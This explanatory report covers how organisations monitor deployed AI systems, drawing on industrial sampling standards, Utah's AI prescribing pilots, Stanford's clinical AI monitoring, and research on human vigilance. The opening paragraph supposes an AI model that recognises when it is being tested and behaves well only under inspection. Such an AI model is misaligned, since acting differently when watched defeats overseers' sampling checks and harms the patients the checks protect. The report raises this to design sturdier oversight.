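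This guarantee assumes that the defect rate is the same during full inspection and sampling. In 1953 the statistician Gerald Lieberman worked out what happens without that assumption. In the worst case, the line makes only perfect items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. With the same i and f, an average of ten defective items come off the line by the time an inspector samples one, and the other nine leave the factory. The next 100 items, all inspected, are perfect. Nine defective items in 110 is 8.2%, more than seven times the promised limit. A lathe is unlikely to behave this way, but an AI model that can tell when it is being tested might, so Lieberman's figure may be the safer one to plan with for such models.

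Skip-lot sampling, which Dodge introduced in the 1950s, applies the idea to whole batches, or "lots". Inspectors first test a sample from every batch. After accepting a set number of batches in a row, they test only a random fraction of batches and accept the rest untested. If they reject a batch, they go back to testing every batch. The method is useful when a supplier has a long record and each test is expensive, as in chemical analysis.

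ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting batches by sampling, has three levels of strictness. Take a batch of 2,000 items, ordinary settings, and an acceptance quality limit (roughly, the worst average defect rate a buyer will tolerate) of 1%. Under normal inspection, inspectors examine 125 items and accept the batch if they find no more than three defective ones. Tightened inspection keeps the sample at 125 but allows only two. Reduced inspection cuts the sample to 50. The standard's 1999 edition sets these conditions for moving between levels:

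| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject two batches within any five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | They accept five batches in a row |
| Tightened | No acceptance at all | They have rejected five batches while on tightened inspection; the supplier has to improve before inspection resumes |
| Normal | Reduced | The "switching score" reaches 30, production is steady, and the responsible authority agrees |
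| Reduced | Normal | They reject one batch, or production becomes irregular or is delayed, or other conditions call for it |

In the 2,000-item example, a batch adds three points to the switching score if it would also have passed under the next stricter quality limit, which here means no more than two defective items. Any other result resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs ten such batches in a row, or 30 points, to earn reduced inspection. One bad batch can return the supplier to normal inspection.

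Reduced inspection also ends when production becomes irregular, even if every batch so far has passed. Under the standard, a disturbance in the factory is effectively a reason to doubt the old record. A new software version or an unfamiliar group of patients should be treated the same way.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah applies a similar set of steps to medical software. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system asks patients about their health, scans their face from five angles, and can prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin. Under rules the state calls hard stops, it must block or hand off certain cases, including patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

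Physicians check the AI prescription system's work in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the size and timing of each stage, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the state's conditions.

- For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
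- In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the system issues prescriptions directly. A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops, and the state's written approval. The company's and the state's accounts differ on how much evidence the first move requires. The company puts 100 patients in the first stage, while the state refers to good results across "hundreds of cases".

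The first stage resembles Dodge's full inspection with i = 100, except that Dodge would have required 100 faultless items in a row. Requiring 95% agreement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, so a system that physicians disagree with 7% of the time would still pass about 29% of the time. That may be acceptable for acne, where two competent dermatologists could easily choose different creams. The pilot allows no serious adverse events, but 100 patients without one leave an upper bound of 3% on the rate, and 500 leave one of 0.6%. Four weeks is also a short time to see the effects of an acne treatment.

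Production lines have no real equivalent of the second stage, in which reviewers check every case, but only after the patient has received the prescription. With 500 patients over eight weeks, about 60 people a week would receive a prescription before a physician saw their case. Patients can fairly easily stop using a cream for spots, so the delay seems reasonable in exchange for learning how the system performs on its own.

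In the third stage, reviewers check 10% of prescriptions. If their checks catch every fault, they will find the first one at about the tenth faulty prescription. If they catch half, they will find it at about the twentieth. The percentage is a poor guide to how soon they will find a fault when the system writes few prescriptions. If it wrote 30 a month and 1% were faulty, reviewers checking three a month would take 33 months, on average, to find a faulty one, even if they caught every fault in the prescriptions they checked.

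Utah's rule for returning to full physician review is clearer than in many such schemes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours if there is a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. The system then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. But all of those triggers are serious events that someone has already noticed, whereas in Dodge's plan a single defect in an ordinary sample is enough to bring back full inspection. Utah's published conditions require a full review of any case in which a physician disagrees with the system, but they don't set a minimum agreement rate for the monthly sample below which physicians must review every case again. Missing a benchmark stops a company from advancing to the next stage, but this does little once the company has reached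 the last stage.

Borrowing from ISO 2859-1 would add at least two more triggers. One is agreement falling below the 95% that justified the lighter review. The other is a change in conditions, such as a new version of the model, a different group of patients, or a new phone camera, even if no error is known. Face scans taken by phone could plausibly be as sensitive to new equipment as mammograms are.

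Utah's earlier agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, is looser. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review decisions for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and decisions for the next 1,000 patients after they do. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The plan lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure for it, and it has no provision for returning to fuller review. However, the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

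According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the physicians' regulator wanted that pilot closed, and state officials replied in April 2026 that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed it before launch. The state has since changed the conditions for the first move. Originally the whole pilot advanced after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, and the state still has to approve the move.

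This improvement matters because a pooled record mostly describes the most common cases. Doctronic's list includes nearly 200 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. If only ten of 250 clean renewals had been for a particular group, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 1.2% for the whole pilot but about 26% for that group.

### Calendars, updates and expiry dates

An organisation can check on a schedule, check whenever something changes, or let its permission to use the system run out unless someone renews it.

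Scheduled reviews work even when nobody knows that anything has changed, which is how most drift begins. But a fault that starts at a random time between two quarterly reviews continues for about 45 days on average before the next one. In the example with ten faulty outputs a day, that adds up to about 450 faulty outputs, even if the review is certain to find the fault. A review would need 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Doing 20 checks a day would take only about 1,800 checks a quarter and find the fault after 50 days on average, although it could take much longer. Where daily checks are practical, they are usually a better use of effort than an occasional large review.

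Checks triggered by updates focus effort where the system's past record is weakest as evidence. An organisation could review every output for a while after each new version, as physicians do in the first stage of the Utah pilot, and then return to sampling. But a team that releases a new version every week cannot collect 3,000 new checks each time, or 156,000 a year. It can instead run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and closely review only those where the results differ. This is quick and takes little work, but it covers only the problems that someone thought to save.

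The bigger weakness is that somebody has to know about the change. Nobody announced that Penn's patients had stopped having blood tests, and NATS knew about its supplier's rewrite but not about the missing check. A deployer should require the developer by contract to announce changes, but that contract doesn't cover changes in the patients, the weather or another supplier's equipment.

An approval that expires stops a system that everyone has forgotten, while an ordinary approval lets it keep running. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's permission for its pilot lasts 12 months from launch, and the company is fully responsible for monitoring during that time. The state can grant at most two 12-month extensions, and neither is automatic, so the pilot ends if nobody renews it.

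Expiry has drawbacks too. A useful system can lapse because an office is short of staff, and patients who depend on it would lose it for reasons unrelated to its performance. Officials who fear that outcome may renew without checking carefully. An annual deadline also doesn't help catch a fault that begins in the second month, so it can only supplement regular sampling.

The value of a renewal depends on the evidence it requires. Suppose Nolla's system wrote 6,000 prescriptions in a year, and physicians reviewed 10% of them and found no faults. Those 600 checks would support a failure rate below 0.5%, provided the reviewers missed nothing and the system stayed the same all year. If the company had replaced the model in the tenth month, only about 100 of the checks would apply to the version up for renewal, and they would only support a rate below 3%, the same as after the first 100 patients.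 A regulator could avoid this by asking for a minimum number of checks on the current version, with the most common and the riskiest kinds of case counted separately.

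## What does the assigned monitor measure, and what happens when a number moves?

A hospital that has decided how many of an algorithm's outputs to check must also decide what to measure and who must respond to a bad result. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for this at Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system. Under this framework, each tool's monitoring plan specifies which measures to track, when to review them, who has to act if they change, and what that person should do. The measures cover system integrity, performance and impact.

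### From running software to useful software

System integrity means that the software runs and receives the data it needs. Engineers watch for outages, errors and side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems. Much of this is easy to automate, because a computer can count its own errors, but these checks miss a lot. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid answers while their quality declines. Penn's mortality algorithm failed this way during the pandemic.

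Performance is whether the outputs remain accurate as patients and medical practice change. Measuring it requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare each output with. Impact is whether the tool still benefits patients and staff. Even a very accurate tool won't benefit them if nobody acts on its output.

Distinguishing the three helps a hospital choose the right repair. Suppose that referrals from a screening tool fall by half. If the tool has stopped receiving laboratory results, an engineer can restore the connection. If it has started flagging the wrong patients, a data scientist may need to retrain it. But if it flags the right patients and busy doctors ignore the messages, retraining would not help.

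### The plan for a hospice screen

One of Stanford's tools identifies hospital patients who may be suitable for hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life. It runs on ChatEHR, the hospital's own system for applying large language models (LLMs) to patient records. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the tool screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, which saves staff 18 to 20 hours of reading a day.

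The measures and results below come from *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). The job titles, which are less certain, come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of Stanford's framework by the vendor OwnYourAI.

| | System integrity | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Records processed, errors, timeouts and response times | Share of replies in which clinicians agree that a flagged patient may be suitable | Share of confirmed patients whom clinicians refer to inpatient hospice care |
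| Reported result | Few errors in more than 7,500 runs of Stanford's seven automated LLM tools | 81% | 20% |
| Timing | Logs from every run, plus periodic checks of the data feed | Feedback during daily work, plus a retest whenever the underlying LLM changes | Tracking of what clinicians do after a flag |
| Who responds | Data and software engineers | Data scientists and specialists in clinical information systems | Business analysts and the managers who own the tool |

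For the retest, Stanford keeps a set of patient records with answers clinicians have agreed on. To check the data feed, staff periodically extract some of those records again and compare them with the original copies. A difference may mean that the feed has lost data or that staff have begun documenting care differently.

The threshold is the least certain part of the plan. Censinet, another vendor, reports in *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare* that Stanford adjusts or retires the tool if too many clinicians reply "Not relevant", but gives no figure. OwnYourAI lists an acceptance band of 75–125% for decisions about retraining or retirement, presumably relative to an expected value. If so, and if the expected referral rate were 20%, the actual rate could range from 15% to 25% before anyone had to reconsider the tool. An upper limit makes sense because a sudden rise in referrals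 might mean the tool had started flagging a different kind of patient.

A post-launch review of all three kinds of measure led Stanford to expand use of the tool beyond its pilot, according to OwnYourAI. But the 81% covers only patients the tool flagged, so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. The 20% may reflect patients' wishes or a lack of places as much as the quality of the flags. Shah and colleagues found the benefit hard to quantify, partly because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

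A target of 81% wouldn't suit every tool either. Stanford's screen for infections after surgery has a target of 10%, meaning that a trained reviewer should confirm about one flagged case in ten. Its developers accepted many false alarms so that the tool would miss few infections. A rise to 81% could mean that it was flagging too few doubtful cases.

Monitoring seems to have led to more changes with another Stanford tool, which looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The tool went live on 15 May 2025. Tsering (2025) explains in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* that after a prediction, staff ask the patient about symptoms, notify the primary care doctor if there are any, and refer the patient to a vascular clinic if appropriate. The clinic then compares blood pressure in the legs and arms. OwnYourAI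 reports that a review found some measures of this process below their required thresholds, and that more patients received a diagnostic workup after Stanford changed the workflow. A review of the model's accuracy alone could have missed the problem, because a patient can drop out at any of these steps even if the prediction was right.

### Why correct answers are scarce

The outcomes needed to check predictions often arrive late. Nobody can score a prediction of death within 180 days until the 180 days have passed, and by then the hospital may have made hundreds more predictions with the same fault.

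It can also take a lot of expert time, so hospitals are tempted to use quicker substitutes such as user ratings. Clinicians can ask ChatEHR's chat window anything about a patient's record. About 5% of users rate the answers, and two-thirds of those ratings are positive. Shah and colleagues also had an LLM compare 719 summaries from the chat window with the underlying records. On average, each summary contained 2.33 claims that the record contradicted or did not support, and half of the summaries contained at least two. The LLM will have made some mistakes, and many of the errors it flagged may have been harmless. Still, a positive rating probably means that an answer looked useful, and few busy doctors will have checked every date and laboratory value before giving one.

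The hardest case is when the correct answer never appears. Stanford Hospital uses a model that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may be getting worse, so they can act in time to keep the patient out of intensive care (Armitage, 2024, *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*). If they succeed, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Researchers call this effect performativity, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats it as a problem of cause and effect.

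### A successful warning that looks like a failure

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh argued that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

In this invented example of 1,000 hospital patients, the tool flags 100 and is equally good in both columns. The only difference is that in the second column staff treat the flagged patients early, which prevents two-thirds of the deteriorations among them.

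| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Staff act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that come true | 60% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations that the tool flagged | 75% | 50% |
| Total deteriorations | 80 | 40 |

Both measures of accuracy have fallen sharply, although the tool has prevented 40 deteriorations. If the treatment worked every time, both measures would fall to zero.

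A monitor who sees only the second column can't tell a good tool that staff use well from a poor tool on a ward with healthier patients, because both would produce the same figures. The total number of deteriorations is more informative, but only if the monitor knows that about 80 would otherwise have occurred.

Retraining can make things worse, because the patients whom the tool used to flag have a risk of only 20% in the new data. If the tool issues a warning at 30%, the retrained version will stop flagging them, staff will stop treating them early, and the 40 deteriorations that early treatment had prevented will occur. Lenert and colleagues recommended including the treatment in the model, so that the model can learn what happens to patients with and without treatment. But if staff treat every flagged patient, the data will contain no untreated flagged patients.

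### Recovering the missing answers

One remedy is to have an expert judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. Clinicians who give feedback on Stanford's hospice screen have just seen its flag and may lean towards agreeing with it. A blind reviewer could also read charts that the tool didn't flag. Shah Lab's figures imply about two minutes per chart, so reading 50 charts a day would take an hour and 40 minutes. If 1% of the unflagged patients were suitable for hospice care, the reviewer would find a missed patient about every other day.

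Blind review works best when the record already contains the answer, as when a reviewer checks whether a scan shows a bleed. It works much less well for predictions. If a patient received early treatment and recovered, the reviewer can only guess what would have happened without it. The treatment may also reveal to the reviewer that there was a warning.

A hospital can instead run a tool silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone who treats patients, so the predictions cannot alter the outcomes. *DEPLOYR* describes Stanford's system for connecting models to live medical records, which can run models this way. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of tools that predict infection complications after abdominal surgery, recommends a silent phase to check whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate the predictions are.

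Patients get no benefit from a silent tool, so hospitals mostly use this method before launch. They can also run a new version silently beside the one in use, but staff still respond to the old version's warnings, which distorts the outcomes for both versions.

After launch, the most direct remedy is to withhold some warnings at random. If the hospital in the example withheld one warning in ten, this would affect ten flagged patients, of whom about six would deteriorate instead of two. The measurement would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Repeating it ten times would narrow the margin to about 10 points but lead to about 40 additional deteriorations.

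Few hospitals could justify withholding warnings once they knew the warnings worked. Withholding them is easier to defend while the benefit is in doubt. It is also easier to defend for patients who only just qualify for a warning, though the results would then apply only to similar patients. A randomised trial provides a similar comparison with proper ethical review. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has been running one on an AI tool meant to prevent blood clots in hospital patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*.

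### Watching the inputs

A monitor who lacks correct answers can still check whether the data going into the tool have changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the same inputs still imply the same outcome. A clinic might start seeing older patients.
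- **Label shift:** the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter, while patients with and without it look the same as before.
- **Concept drift:** the same inputs come to imply a different outcome, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new treatment.

They propose a sequence of statistical tests. The monitor first compares data from before and after deployment to see whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution. If they probably don't, the next test is whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance, τ:

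M(before) − M(now) > τ

The monitor measures performance with a metric such as accuracy. If performance has fallen too far, the monitor looks for the groups of patients most affected, then collects correct answers for them. Finding these groups first saves expert time because the scarce answers are collected where they are most useful.

At Penn, the share of appointments without a preceding laboratory test rose during the pandemic. The hospital could have detected the rise within weeks by testing for a change in that share, long before it knew which patients had died. With 1,000 appointments from each period, a rise that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

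However, a statistically significant change may not matter. With 100,000 appointments in each period, even a rise of 0.4 percentage points in that share would be significant at the usual 5% level but affect hardly any patients. A monitor who tests 100 unrelated inputs at that level can also expect about five false alarms each time. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit false alarms across many tests, but someone still has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

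For slow changes, a monitor can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which several research groups have applied to medical AI, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes. The chart adds up small deviations until they reach a limit:

new sum = max(0, old sum + observed value − target − allowance)

Suppose the target for missing tests is 18%, the allowance for ordinary variation is one percentage point, and the limit on the running sum is eight points. If the share rises to 21% and stays there, the sum grows by two points a month and reaches the limit in the fourth month. An alarm triggered only by a single month above 24% would never go off.

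None of these input tests can detect pure concept drift, because it leaves the inputs unchanged. In Dolin and colleagues' scheme, the test for concept drift needs correct answers as well as inputs. So a hospital that relies on input tests still has to collect some correct answers at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Comparing the tool with other models

When the correct answer isn't available, a monitor can also compare a tool's output with that of other software. In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues describe a method for tools that look for bleeding in brain scans. They trained five other models, with different designs, to do the same task, and for each scan they count how many agree with the main tool. The radiologist can have more confidence in the result if all five agree,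 and can take a closer look or ask a colleague if few or none do.

The method needs only the main tool's output, which is an advantage for hospitals because they can't see the internal workings of most commercial products. It also gives a result while the radiologist is still looking at the scan. Fang and colleagues tested it on nearly 3,000 scans and found that it worked best with four or five comparison models.

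Warnings about disagreement improved accuracy when the main tool reported a bleed, whether bleeds were common or rare, but when it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. Suppose, for example, that warnings appear on 60% of the tool's mistakes and 10% of its correct results. Among 1,000 scans that the tool marks as clear, 50 of them wrongly, radiologists would get 30 useful warnings and 95 false ones. If only five results were wrong, they would get three useful warnings and about 100 false ones. A department that sees few bleeds might reasonably switch off the warnings for clear scans.

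The models can also agree with one another and all be wrong, for example if a new scanner confused all six in the same way. Fang and colleagues found that the comparison models mostly erred on scans that are hard for people too, such as those with very faint bleeds. They also found that performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because the training data did not represent some groups well. A hospital still needs labelled scans to train the comparison models, so the method reduces the need for ground truth but does not remove it.

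### Who can switch it off?

Detecting a change is useful only if someone can act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. They warn that giving overseers responsibility without the power to intervene creates only an illusion of control. In their example of a brain-scan tool, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

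Naveed and colleagues found that existing methods largely automate detecting problems, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. They also found little evidence on how well the methods work. Of the 78 sources they reviewed that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live use. Cases in which a hospital did act are therefore worth examining closely.

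In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, describes the decision. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the letter, decided to deactivate it. The letter does not identify who first noticed the problem.

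The evidence was an excess of alerts, which a hospital can see without waiting for final diagnoses. A later study of 24 American hospitals, led by Andrew Wong, found that daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% between the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the additional alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so the count alone could not show how accurate the model was. But the increase was a good reason to investigate the model, and the committee had the authority to stop it.

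The model also had an older weakness that a jump in alerts could not reveal. In 2021, Wong and other Michigan researchers published a study of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the findings, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). If the study is right, a hospital that simply restored the alert once alert numbers returned to normal would have gone back to a tool that missed two in three patients with sepsis.

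Later work showed how much the result depends on which predictions are counted. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, published *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's model scored the one with sepsis higher 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model may partly have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A monitor who scored all the predictions together would have greatly overestimated the model's value as an early warning.

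Other sepsis tools have done better. In 2024, Aaron Boussina and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego reported that hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%, after two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. Counting deaths avoids the problem in the invented example, because preventing a death improves the result instead of making a warning look false. But the study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in care could explain part of the improvement.

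## Why do people miss failures in systems that usually work?

A hospital committee can switch off a failing tool only after someone notices the failure, and people are bad at noticing rare failures. Psychologists have found three separate reasons. People's attention fades during a long watch. They are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. And when they have other work to do, they pay less attention to an automated system that usually works. This is called automation complacency when they check the system less than its risks warrant. All three could affect the same analyst in one afternoon, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

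### Attention fades

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. In results he published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, with most of the decline in detection occurring within the first hour.

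People may miss these failures partly because their minds wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's thoughts strayed from the task between 24% and 60% of the time. In one flight-simulator study it describes, pilots who had more automation and did not need to interact with it tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters rather than planning ahead. The review also cites an analysis of NASA's aviation incident reports, in which 77% of the incidents that suggested over-reliance on automation probably involved a lapse in vigilance. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lapse in vigilance is often what makes an analyst suspect over-reliance.

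Fading attention matters most when a signal is brief and the watcher can't control the pace. An analyst reading a monthly report doesn't have to keep watch for two hours and can return to the report after a break. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms at their own pace for about an hour. In the first of two experiments, the average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter of the session to 6.9 in the last, but the number of targets found did not fall measurably.

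### Rare targets

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs from the classic attention experiments because the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. People still miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in 100 did.

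Experts have the same problem at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The setting might explain some of it, because in the later session no patient was waiting for results and a false alarm had no consequences.

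People miss rare failures partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image.

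The reluctance to report can be quite reasonable. Let π be the share of cases that contain a target. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a searcher should report a target only when the evidence favours one by a factor of more than

((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of the cases contain a target and 99 when one in 100 does. A searcher is right to become much more cautious about reporting when targets are that rare. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in cancer screening, the factor at one in 100 is 1 again, and the searcher should report anything that looks more like a target than not. The formula doesn't justify looking at fewer objects, because people have no evidence about objects they haven't looked at.

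A reviewer checking an algorithm that makes one error in 1,000 outputs is looking for something rarer than breast cancer in screening, where about three or four women in 1,000 have it. Even if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, fewer may get through overall. In Wolfe's experiment, missed targets made up 3.5% of all images when targets were common and 0.3% when they were rare. But a check that finds no errors is weaker evidence of reliability when reviewers miss faults, and nobody will know how much weaker unless someone has measured the reviewers' miss rate.

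### Checking reliable automation less

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people took part in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer, in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants had to step in when the routine missed one.

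For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or nine of the 16 malfunctions caught in every ten minutes. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught only about one in three of the automation's failures, compared with roughly four in five for those whose automation kept changing. Without automation, people caught over 70% of the malfunctions.

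In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. So the loss came from the combination of steady automation and competing work, and boredom alone can't explain it.

The conditions in this experiment were very different from those in a hospital or a control room. The participants were not pilots, and even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes. Gouraud and colleagues mention operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours. No laboratory experiment could run long enough to reproduce that, but people seem unlikely to watch such a system more closely than one that fails 12 times an hour.

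Later studies have mostly supported the main finding. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises eye-tracking research which found that people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where it was hard to overlook, and participants still missed failures. Both experts and novices are susceptible. In one study, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who did the whole job by hand.

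### Sensible or careless?

A careful operator can still miss a failure. Suppose an operator has good reason to check a gauge once every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for three minutes. The operator will miss that fault 70% of the time while doing exactly what the job requires. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made an argument of this kind in 2000. Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to diagnose complacency only from the errors it supposedly causes. They report an alternative method that compares how often people check with how often they should.

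By that standard, the 1993 experiment shows that people caught fewer failures, but not that they used their time badly, because it didn't establish the best rate of checking. The strongest evidence that they did use their time badly comes from the group with changing automation, which had the same manual jobs and caught more than twice as large a share of failures. Unless that group did worse at tracking or fuel management as a result, the others could have caught more failures without doing worse at their manual jobs.

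People who know a system well may also be selective about when they watch it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers in four British signalling centres for 90 minutes each. Their automated route-setting system had run on parts of the network for decades. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers use their experience to decide when to step in. The researchers recorded how much time each signaller spent monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or on "quiet time", which included reading a newspaper. Signallers behaved differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. The strongest factor in their trust was how well they understood the system, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most.

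A signaller who knows which junctions the software handles badly can reasonably relax when no train is near them. But this habit offers little protection against new faults, such as those introduced by an update.

Checking less can also make sense for the checker even when it is a mistake for everyone else. In the earlier sampling formula, the best share of outputs to check rises with the square root of the harm from a faulty one, so someone who bears all the effort of checking but only 1% of the harm would choose to check a tenth as often. In the example where the best rate was 52 checks a day, that person would do about five. Better training would not change this calculation, but making the checks an assigned part of someone's job might.

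### Why a second checker may add little

The obvious answer to an unreliable checker is to add another. If two people each catch 70% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Together they catch 91%. More generally, a pair who catch shares a and b will together catch

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

A second checker helps less if sharing the job makes both people less careful. If each goes from catching 70% of faults to catching 45%, the pair catches about 70%, the same as one careful person. A second checker also helps less if both miss the same faults. If no human reader can see 30% of the faults, ten checkers will do no better than one very good one.

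Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. In older experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than they did alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested whether this also happens when people monitor a machine. In the study, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, exchanged coolant, and checked an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Half of them were told that a partner shared the checking but not the other two tasks.

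People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses (78%) on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners covered 125 (87%), which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but a study this small could easily fail to detect a real improvement from 78% to 87%. The automation also made no errors, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not whether they detected failures.

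Two further experiments, in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only their team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked and detected about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person.

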